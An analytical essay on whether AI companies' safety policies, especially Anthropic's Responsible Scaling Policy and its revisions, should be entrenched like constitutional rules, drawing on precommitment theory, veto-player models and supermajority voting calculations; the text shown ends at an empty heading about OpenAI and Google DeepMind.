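# Constitutional entrenchment as a model for binding AI companies' safety policies

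## What AI safety policies promise and how easily they change

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of these three publishes a safety policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards or pauses that follow if a model has them. Anthropic issued the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. By March 2026 eleven other companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the research blog of GovAI, an AI policy institute. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union also used the policies as a starting point. But most of what the policies promise is still voluntary, and each company can change its own policy.

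Constitutions deal with the same difficulty. People in power promise to respect courts or elections and later find the promise in their way. Constitution-makers therefore make some rules harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by demanding a two-thirds majority or a second vote after an election. A company could borrow the technique for its safety policy. (The "constitution" that Anthropic uses in training its models is a different thing: it describes how a model should behave, not how the company governs itself.)

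### An if-then commitment

The core of a safety policy is a conditional promise. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to apply its "ASL-3" safeguards if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are graded sets of measures loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Level 3 measures must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from thieves without state backing.

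If Anthropic could not show that a model fell well short of the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If the safeguards were not ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It also had to pause training any model of equal or greater capability until the security measures were in place.

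A change to a safety policy is a loosening if it lowers the protection the policy requires, and a tightening if it raises it. Moving a threshold so that fewer models reach it is a loosening, even if the safeguards stay the same. The amendment rule determines who must agree to a change, by what majority and after what delay. A rule is entrenched if it is harder to change than an ordinary decision of the same body. By that definition, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is barely entrenched, since the company's board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects most of the board.

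### Where a company can write a promise down

A promise's strength depends partly on the document that contains it. Stockholders own a company's shares and vote on a few large matters, above all on who sits on the board. The board of directors holds legal authority over the company, appoints the chief executive and usually decides by simple majority. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the company's highest internal legal document. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh against the stockholders' financial interest. The table shows the usual rules in Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies.

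| Where the promise stands | What it is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post | A public statement of intent | Management, at any time |
| Safety policy | A published set of internal rules | Whoever the policy names; at Anthropic, the board after consulting the LTBT |
| Board resolution | A recorded decision of the directors | A later majority of the board |
| Bylaws | Rules on meetings, officers and procedure | The stockholders, and also the board alone if the charter allows it |
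| Charter | The founding document, on file with the state | The board proposes and a majority of the voting shares approves, unless the charter asks for more |
| Trust agreement | The document that sets out trustees' powers and duties | The parties that the agreement names |
| Special share | A share with a particular right under the charter, such as electing directors | Board and stockholders through a charter amendment, normally with the holder's consent |

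The order is only a rough guide to how hard each document is to change. A bylaw that the board can amend alone is about as easy to change as a resolution, and a charter is fairly easy to change where one founder controls most of the votes. Even a document that is hard to amend protects only the commitments written into it. Public benefit status lets Anthropic's directors give up profit for safety, but it does not oblige them to keep any particular capability threshold.

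*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched its public share offering on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion. In its registration statement, the company warned investors that its governance structure may make it difficult for voting shareholders to replace directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. That structure protects the people who decide on the RSP but doesn't stop them from changing its text.

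### Nine versions in thirty-four months

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a changelog of every version since the first.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; replaces fixed tests with a reasoned case; lengthens the interval between full evaluations |
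| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for weapons help to state programmes; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Takes sophisticated insiders out of the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy; drops the implied commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the automated-research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
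| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the LTBT request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the automated-research threshold again; lets fewer staff see unredacted risk reports; requires disclosure of redactions |

Eight revisions in just under 34 months average about one every four months, but the pace varied. The first version lasted almost thirteen months. After the rewrite of February 2026, four revisions followed within 134 days, roughly one every five weeks. Version 3.4 appears to still be in force in early December 2026.

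Some of the revisions loosened a rule soon after it began to constrain the company. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its published log of updates that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic explained that the short interval had led to rushed and poorer tests, which is plausible, and three days is a trivial breach. Version 2.1 is a more serious case. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained models that needed ASL-3. When Claude 4 Opus came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the promise was gone. Anthropic's version history page did not highlight the change, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page discussed it.

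Other revisions are hard to classify as loosening or tightening. Before May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons concerned models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The later wording covers damage comparable to COVID-19, which is a tightening. But it also requires that the model be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is a harder test to meet and so probably a loosening. Any rule that treats loosening and tightening differently will need somebody to judge cases like this one.

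The version count also misses changes outside the policy. Since February 2026, many of Anthropic's more specific aims have been in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the RSP names no body that must approve changes to the roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company removed a goal on testing its own safeguards after meeting it ahead of schedule. That removal was harmless, but the company could use the same process to remove a goal it had failed to meet. Anthropic does promise to "strive to avoid" weakening goals merely because it cannot reach them.

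### The February 2026 rewrite

The commitment to pause was the best-known part of the original policy. Anthropic (2023) wrote that following its scheme implied a commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. From October 2024, the policy opened with a broader public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024).

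In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic said it could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. It also said that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose such a risk. The second version added a broader exception. In a footnote that remains in Version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. In return, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The changelog's list of "most notable changes" for the second version omits this exception.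 Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, even though many readers took the commitment to pause as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the commitment. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund list other commitments that Anthropic dropped or weakened. The policy no longer specifies safeguards for two capability levels ahead. Security strong enough to stop theft by states, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic also no longer requires itself, once a model can do the work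 of an entry-level researcher, to write an "affirmative case", a documented argument that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic kept much of the earlier policy, including the officer responsible for it, the anonymous channel for reporting violations and the yearly outside review of procedural compliance. It also kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. The new policy adds Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If that explanation relies on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

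The most fundamental change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards. Under the old text, as Williams and Freund describe it, the company began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Under the new text, it strengthens its safeguards only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies may produce the same safeguards in a race, but to go ahead under the old one, Anthropic had to invoke the exit clause, which would draw publicity. Now it can go ahead if it explains its reasons in a report.

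Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but changed their minds after studying it more closely, particularly because they think the Roadmap and the Risk Reports make the company more transparent and help compensate for what it dropped. On balance, they also prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy's influence never depended on ironclad commitments. The preference for honesty and Karnofsky's defence both have force, but they concern the value of a promise that was easy to drop and leave open what a firmly entrenched one would have been worth.

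Anthropic dropped its old commitments when they were close to taking effect. On 10 February 2026 it stated that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the entry-level-researcher threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it removed the threshold. The timing does not prove a motive. Anthropic had a reasonable argument that a company is tempted not to admit reaching a threshold that triggers burdensome requirements, and it still published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

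On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the policy's one remaining research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as basing this on models it expects rather than models it has observed. Five days earlier, METR, an independent evaluation group, had found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models were already past the early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The closest equivalent threshold in Version 2.2 required, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Version 3.4 instead attaches research projects on security, comprehensive logging, alignment tests and published reports to the threshold. Because the old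 threshold applied to individual models, it is uncertain whether Anthropic would already have owed the stronger protection, but the loosening had begun to matter within nine months.

Anthropic had revised its policy three times by the end of 2025, more often than its main rivals. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its safety standards if a rival releases a model first (The AI Downside, *AI Safety Frameworks*, 2026). The clause closely resembles Anthropic's 2024 footnote, so both companies' policies share this weakness.

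Flexibility has also helped protect safety. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the company's recent measures as voluntary steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, it can end them at will.

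A constitutional rule strict enough to save the commitment to pause from the loosening of February 2026 might also have preserved the autonomous-replication trigger of 2023. Anthropic gave up that trigger a year later because it no longer believed that those capabilities called for ASL-3 safeguards. Unless the rule distinguished loosening from tightening, it would also have slowed the April 2026 amendment that gave the trustees a say over outside review.

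## Ulysses and the Sirens: the theory of binding oneself

Whether to entrench a safety policy depends on why the company would later want to change it. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using a story from the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures every sailor who hears it to his death. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however hard he begs. This allows him to hear the song and survive.

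The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) uses this story to develop a theory of imperfect rationality. Ulysses falls between a fully rational person, who would not need to be tied up, and a wholly impulsive one, who would never think of it. He knows he is weak, so he achieves indirectly what someone with a stronger will could achieve directly. Elster calls this precommitment, which means restricting one's own future choices because one expects to choose badly.

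### What counts as binding oneself

*Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell 2025), a dissertation on constitutional precommitment, explains Elster's five conditions with everyday cases. The last column applies the conditions to a company.

| Elster's condition | Everyday case | Company case |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts now in order to make a certain later decision more likely | A smoker stops buying cigarettes; one who merely forgets the packet at home does not qualify | The board adopts a pause rule so that it will pause, rather than for publicity |
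| The act changes the later options, and the new set does not contain all the old ones | A patient asks the pharmacist for small doses instead of leaving the bottle in another room | The board can no longer loosen the rule by an ordinary vote |
| The act sets off a causal process in the outside world | Resolving to be firm is not enough | A trustee or a contract stands in the way |
| The act meets less resistance now than the later decision would have met without it | A heavy smoker cuts down gradually | The board adopts the rule before any model is near the threshold |
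| The person does something, rather than failing to do something | A child who never questions a strict upbringing has not bound himself | A company that never got round to a risky project has promised nothing |

Verbeek (2007) states the second condition more strictly. Let F be the options a person would have had later without the act, and F′ the options left after it. F′ must be a proper subset of F, meaning that the act removes at least one option and adds none.

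Under that definition, Anthropic's RSP is hardly a precommitment, since the board can still loosen it. It resembles what Elster called a decision to decide, a resolution with nothing outside the will to support it.

Elster also allowed for softer methods. A smoker who tells his friends that he is quitting can still smoke, but they will make sarcastic comments if he does. Elster thought that changing the rewards in this way, along with changing one's own desires, was probably more useful in ordinary life than making the bad choice physically impossible. A published safety policy works the same way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own public standards. The embarrassment depends on who is watching and how good the company's excuse is.

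People also bind themselves for different reasons. One is to guard against passions such as anger or fear, which cloud judgement for a while and then pass. Another is to guard against predictable changes in preference, which happen even to people who stay calm. A plan that is best for its maker when announced may no longer be best when it is time to act, as when a central bank promises low inflation and later stands to gain from surprise inflation. Economists call this time inconsistency. A third reason is to gain a strategic advantage over someone else.

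The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the strategic case for binding oneself. Two bargainers often know that each would accept any deal within a certain range, so neither can convincingly refuse a poor offer within it. A bargainer who destroys his own ability to give way can end the haggling in his favour. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls concluding as a graduate student that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw the idea confirmed.

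A chief executive who can waive a model's safeguards may give in to an investor who wants the model released before they are ready. The investor has much less reason to press the chief executive if only an outside trustee can waive them. Binding oneself is less reliable against rivals, because it works only if the rival can see the commitment and would rather adjust to it than exploit it. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity.

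### Limits that make decisions possible

Elster's 1979 book suggested, in a short passage, that periodic elections could be an electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. Others had said much the same of constitutions, which Friedrich Hayek compared to Peter sober binding Peter drunk. The obvious difficulty with this comparison is that the people bound by a constitution may not be the people who wrote it. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people living now.

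Holmes answers that constitutional rules resemble the rules of grammar, which restrict what people can say but also make it possible to say anything at all. Kis (2009) spells out the reasoning in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. A crowd of individuals cannot decide anything together until it has settled on a procedure. If every loser could reopen the procedure, no decision would stand. The founders therefore help later generations to govern themselves by making the procedure hard to change. St. John, reviewing Holmes's later book *Passions and Constraint* under the same title, notes that this defence is instrumental because it justifies limits on the majority as a way to keep democracy working, whereas other liberals justify them by appeal to individual rights.

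Companies have rules of this enabling kind. Without rules for who sits on the board and how it votes, a company could not make decisions as a company. A rule about who must approve a loosening of the safety policy, and on what evidence, is similar. A rule that the company must pause at a particular capability threshold is different, because it removes a choice from people who already have a working procedure for making it. Holmes's argument therefore supports entrenching the rule for amending the policy more than it supports entrenching the threshold.

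The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose criticisms Kis presents and responds to, makes the same distinction. He calls settling on a procedure "pre-decision" and reserves "precommitment" for disabling oneself from making particular decisions. A defence of pre-decision doesn't by itself justify precommitment.

### Why a people is not Ulysses

Waldron's main objection is that Ulysses is one man, lucid before the song and bewitched during it, while a people consists of many persons who disagree in good faith about justice and rights even when they are calm. As Whittington (2012) explains in *An Indispensable Feature*, Waldron calls this lasting disagreement part of the "circumstances of politics". When a later majority wants to undo what an earlier one entrenched, this shows only that opinion has shifted, and nothing marks out the earlier majority as the people's true self. Entrenching its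 view gives one side of a live dispute a lasting advantage, and the comparison with Ulysses makes that look like self-control.

The objection applies to AI companies with some force. People who care equally about safety disagreed in 2023, and still disagree, about whether a pause by one developer alone reduces catastrophic risk. A board that had entrenched the commitment to pause would have bound its company to one side of that disagreement.

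Waldron also points out that Ulysses gives his crew an exact order, which they carry out without using their own judgement. Judges who apply a constitution have to interpret abstract principles, so they substitute their judgement for that of the people they constrain. His example is a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend. The arrangement depends on the friend's judgement, which the drinker does not fully control. A purely mechanical lock would avoid this, but it would keep the keys even in an emergency, as in Rothwell's variation, where the drinker's child falls ill at a party and everyone else is drunk or has no licence.

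Waldron also rejects the claim that panics justify strong entrenchment. He argues that they are brief, so a delaying procedure could deal with them and leave the majority in charge.

Elster came to share some of these doubts. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to *Ulysses Unbound*, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He adds that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

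The book goes further, in passages that Rothwell quotes. A person has a part that plans ahead and can restrain the impulsive parts, but society has "neither an ego nor an id", and no group within it has an inherent claim to speak for the general interest. A person can also have somebody else enforce a commitment, but hardly anything outside society can do the same for it. Elster allows that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund can make it costly to break a commitment, but they cannot make it impossible. Amendment clauses are also a problem, because a constitution without one may lock a society into rules that destroy it, while a constitution with one may fail to stop the society from destroying itself.

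### Replies

Kis concedes that people disagree and assumes that everyone involved is public-spirited, but he still finds a reason to bind. Elected politicians sometimes defer to a popular belief they know is mistaken, because they expect to lose the next election if they don't and think the rival party would do more harm. Their position, rather than a loss of judgment like the one Ulysses feared, leads them to a decision they would reject on its merits, and sometimes that decision violates somebody's rights. Judges do not face re-election and must hear the complaint in detail. So citizens who disagree about which laws are just may still agree that laws subject to judicial review are more likely to be just.

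On independent judgement, Kis replies that people can control a guardian without giving exact orders, by removing the guardian or overruling the decision afterwards. He thinks amending the constitution to reverse a court should be hard, but within reach of a broad and lasting coalition.

This reply fits AI developers better than the original story does. A company whose leaders sincerely want safety may still release a model too early because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. One can want to constrain such a company without thinking its leaders greedy or foolish. But Kis's argument works only if the guardian is more likely to be right. Judges have a strict procedure and expert help, while trustees who see only what management shows them might do worse than the board.

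Rothwell argues instead that people can have commitments they never chose. She accepts that constitutional precommitment is undemocratic, which she regards as "quite the point of a constitution". She seems right about the car keys, because the drinker wanted to lose control of them. Her wider claim is less useful here, because it may show that a later board can inherit a commitment, but not that an earlier board was justified in creating it.

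### The company at the mast

In a company, the person closest to Ulysses is a founder who adopts a rule and is still in charge when it begins to hurt. Most entrenchment would also restrain later directors and managers, which is the situation Seip described. Stockholders are in between. Someone who buys shares after reading about the rule in a prospectus has accepted it in a way that a citizen born under a constitution has not, but earlier investors may have had no such choice. Binding others is also easier to defend when the rule protects outsiders, such as the people a dangerous model could harm, who have no vote in the company.

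The firm has more internal order than Elster's society, since its board has legal authority over management. But the board isn't necessarily the calm, far-sighted part of it. Directors depend on the votes of whoever elects them, and if those voters are ordinary stockholders, the board will be as tempted by revenue as anyone.

Revenue and investor pressure are the clearest Sirens, since they grow as a model becomes more valuable, without indicating how dangerous it is. Rivals are harder to classify, because a competitor's progress tempts a company to cut corners but also changes what a pause would achieve. An exit clause that depends on competitors' behaviour, such as Anthropic's footnote of 2024, therefore mixes a temptation with a legitimate reason. The comparison also fails in one respect, because commercial pressure lasts as long as the company does, whereas Ulysses' ship sails out of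 earshot and the crew can untie him.

At present Anthropic's board controls the commitments that bind it, while the LTBT looks on. The company could change this more easily than a state could, because it sits inside a legal system where a court can enforce its charter and a trustee or contractual partner can hold a veto. Elster's worry that nobody outside holds the ropes is therefore less serious for a firm, provided that its promise is in a document that outsiders can enforce. Otherwise the promise depends on habits and conscience. *Rules Within or Without*, an article on Adam Smith's account of self-control, discusses such internal tactics as the alternative to external devices and how they could escape self-deception.

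### Tempted or better informed

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer, they can trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him up, because Circe has told him what the song will do. An AI company writing a safety policy has no such warning. If its board later asks to loosen a threshold, it may be giving in to pressure, or it may have learned that the threshold was wrong.

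Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy shows signs of both learning and temptation. The company had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of weapons misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The designers of the early policies had imagined a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous models, but what Anthropic learned suggested a wide grey zone. The rule itself also created temptation. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models had not reached the next thresholds, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

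Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it took effect, so Anthropic was not acting in a passing panic. The short delay that Waldron recommends as a guard against panics would probably have changed nothing.

If the later self is tempted, the company should write precise rules in advance and give the power to change them to someone who gains nothing from a release. That person should be slow to accept new arguments, because people under pressure are good at finding them. If the later self is better informed, the company should do nearly the opposite. It should write broad standards, let the people closest to the evidence apply them, and make revision quick. A request to loosen the rule is therefore a reason to tighten it if the later self is tempted, but a reason to loosen it if the later self is better informed. Economists call this a trade-off between commitment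 and flexibility.

The rope-holder can learn more from the directors' reasons for the request than from their sincerity, since a tempted board can be entirely sincere. A new experiment showing that a model gives weapon-makers less help than feared should persuade a scientist who owns no shares in the company, but the fact that a large customer is waiting for the model should not.

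## Supermajorities and the consent of several bodies

A company can make its safety policy harder to loosen by requiring more board votes or the agreement of a second body. Constitutions often do both. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that whether such requirements keep a rule in place depends less on how many people must agree than on how far apart their views are.

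### Veto players on a line

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed for a change. In the simplest version of the theory, each veto player has a favourite point on a line of possible policies and prefers policies closer to that point. Suppose the line runs from 0, a safety policy with no requirements, to 10, a policy that stops all development. The chief executive prefers 3, the board 5 and the trustees 7, and all three must agree to any change.

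Suppose the current policy is at 6. The chief executive and the board want to loosen it, but the trustees refuse because that would move it farther from 7, the level they prefer. The other two also refuse to let the trustees tighten it. Every policy from 3 to 7 is stuck because any change would make either the chief executive or the trustees worse off. Outside that range, they can agree on a change. If the policy is at 9, for example, all three would accept anything between 5 and 9.

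The locked range would still run from 3 to 7 without the board's veto, because any change that suits both the chief executive and the trustees also suits everyone between them, including the board. Tsebelis calls this absorption. A company could name five approvers and gain almost nothing from four of them, because protection against loosening depends only on the strictest approver's position.

The outcome also depends on who has the right to make proposals. If the policy is at 9, a chief executive who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose something just above 5, which leaves the trustees barely better off than they were at 9.

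A voting threshold inside one body has a similar effect. Suppose seven directors favour policies at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If four votes are enough to change the policy, only 5, the median director's favourite, is safe, because at least four directors would vote to move any other policy towards 5. A five-vote threshold protects policies from 4 to 6, the third and fifth directors' favourites, and a six-vote threshold protects those from 3 to 7, the second and sixth directors' favourites. In general, if a change needs q votes out of n, and q is more than half, the protected range runs from the favourite of member n − q + 1 to that of member q, with members ordered by their favourite policies. Supermajority thresholds and requirements for several bodies' consent both block tightening as readily as loosening.

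A second body can also help to tell a tempted board from a better-informed one. If the policy is at 6 and reassuring test results lower all three favourites by 2, the trustees, now at 5, will accept any policy between 4 and 6. If a waiting customer lowers only the chief executive's and the board's favourites, the trustees will still refuse to lower the policy. A supermajority of directors is worse at telling these cases apart, because the same customer tempts all the directors.

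Tsebelis's later chapter *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* mentions weak evidence that fits the theory. In a cross-country analysis by Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, the number of approving bodies was the only procedural variable that pointed in the expected direction.

### What a higher threshold costs

More consent does not always give more protection, so a company may have reason not to require unanimity. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why groups rarely require it. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which decisions the group will face. That person expects external costs, the harms that other people's decisions will impose. These costs fall as the required number of votes rises, reaching zero at unanimity, when everyone can block a harmful decision. The person also expects decision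 costs, the time and effort of reaching agreement. These rise with the required number of votes and climb steeply near unanimity, because each remaining member can demand concessions for agreeing.

If E(q) is the external costs and D(q) the decision costs when q votes are necessary, the best q minimises E(q) + D(q). There is no general reason for this q to be a simple majority, and it differs from one kind of decision to another. A group should require broad agreement where a wrong decision would do great harm and let a few people settle routine matters.

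For an AI company, the argument favours a higher threshold for lowering a safeguard than for correcting a definition. But Buchanan and Tullock's external costs reach zero at unanimity only because everyone the decision affects has a vote. The people a dangerous model could harm have no vote on the company's board, so even a unanimous board can impose large costs on them. That is a reason to bring in someone who represents outsiders, instead of just asking more directors to agree.

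A voting threshold must also withstand attempts to change it. *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), by Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, models this problem. Members who expect to often want change prefer a low threshold, while those who expect to resist it prefer a high one. A voting rule is self-stable if no alternative would win enough votes under the existing rule to replace it.

Suppose that loosening a safety policy takes the votes of five of seven directors, but changing the voting rule takes only four. Four directors who want a looser policy can cut the threshold to four and then loosen the policy. If changing the rule also takes five votes, they can do neither. Barberà and Jackson proved that for some groups, no single threshold for both ordinary decisions and rule changes is self-stable. If the group can use a different threshold for each, a self-stable pair always exists.

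### Seven directors and five trustees

An example shows how much protection a supermajority or a second body's consent could give. Suppose each of seven directors accepts a proposed loosening with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k accept is C(7, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(7−k), where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick k directors out of seven. Summing over the outcomes with enough votes gives a 0.71 chance of passing if four votes are required, 0.42 if five are and 0.16 if six are. Now suppose a majority of five trustees must also approve, and each trustee accepts with probability 0.6, independently of everyone else. The trustees approve with probability 0.68, so the chance that both bodies approve by simple majority is 0.71 × 0.68, or 0.48.

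A low pass rate is not good in itself, because a company should be able to drop a rule that has proved mistaken. The table therefore also shows a sound loosening, which each member accepts with probability 0.8, and an unsound one, which each member accepts with probability 0.4. The last column does not assume independence.

| Rule | Independent votes, 0.6 each | Sound loosening, 0.8 each | Unsound loosening, 0.4 each | Shared mood, 0.6 on average |
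|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 directors | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 5 of 7 directors | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 6 of 7 directors | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 4 of 7 directors and 3 of 5 trustees | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.62 |

Raising the threshold from four votes to five stops about two-thirds of the unsound loosenings that would otherwise pass, and blocks a modest number of sound ones. Raising it to six stops few additional unsound loosenings and blocks many more sound ones. Adding the trustees stops slightly more unsound loosenings than the five-vote rule and blocks slightly fewer sound ones, partly because it brings in five more judgements.

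But directors and trustees read the same reports, talk to the same managers and face the same competitive pressure. For the last column, suppose that a mood favouring loosening prevails with probability 0.625. Each member accepts a proposal with probability 0.9 during that mood and 0.1 otherwise. Each still accepts 60% of proposals overall, but they now mostly accept the same ones. Requiring the trustees' consent lowers the chance of passing only from 0.624 to 0.618, and even requiring six votes out of seven lets more than half of the proposals through.

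If the shared mood didn't affect the trustees and each judged independently, still accepting 60% of the time, the chance of passing would fall to 0.43. The trustees can be useful without being stricter than the directors, as long as the two groups don't make the same mistakes at the same time. Buchanan and Tullock similarly concluded that a second parliamentary chamber is worth having only if its members represent people on a different basis from the first.

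Two bodies can vote alike because the same person appointed their members, just as they can when the same mood affects both. A chief executive who chooses both the directors and the trustees will probably choose people who agree with each other, so the second vote will seldom change the result.

### Consultation and consent at Anthropic

Under Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". This makes the board a veto player, but not the trust. With the positions used above, the chief executive could move a policy from 6 to about 4 even if the trustees objected, because the board, at 5, would accept anything between 4 and 6. If the trust had to consent, the policy would stay at 6.

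The Responsible Scaling Officer can also block a change by declining to propose it, but this veto is weak because the RSP doesn't give the officer a fixed term or protection from replacement. The trust has no right to propose changes, so it depends on management to propose any tightening it wants.

Consultation is still somewhat useful. Trustees may notice a mistake, and directors have a reason to listen to them because the trust can generally remove the directors it elects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The change clause also sets no minimum consultation period and does not require the board to answer or publish objections.

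On some other matters the RSP gives the trust more than advice.

| Matter | Who decides | The trust's part |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the RSP | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | Gives its view |
| An ordinary Risk Report and the release plans that depend on it | The chief executive and the officer | Learns of the decision afterwards |
| A Risk Report in which the danger from other companies' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | The board and the trust | Must approve |
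| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board | Must approve |
| Whether to hold an outside review of a Risk Report | Anthropic, unless the trust asks for one | Can require it |
| Whether a Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted" | The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust | Can decide this alone |

Only two kinds of decision need the trust's approval, and both vetoes have gaps. Under the RSP, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy and must also approve each Risk Report. Even an officer acting in good faith could therefore keep a report from the trust, if they thought the comparison with other companies' models played only a minor role.

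The other weakness is the one that Barberà and Jackson describe. The trust's approval rights are written in the RSP, which the board can change after consulting the trust. The board therefore doesn't need the trust's consent to remove the trust's right to approve Risk Reports. The veto would be more durable if it were in a document that the board cannot change alone, and if it covered changes to the veto itself.

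The effect of requiring the trust's consent also depends on the directors it elects. If they share the trustees' views, the trust's veto will add nothing to the board's vote. It will matter more if directors grow closer to management once appointed, or if the founders have overruled the trust on who sits on the board. A consent rule would have stopped the February 2026 rewrite only if a majority of the trustees preferred the old text.

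### The change clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

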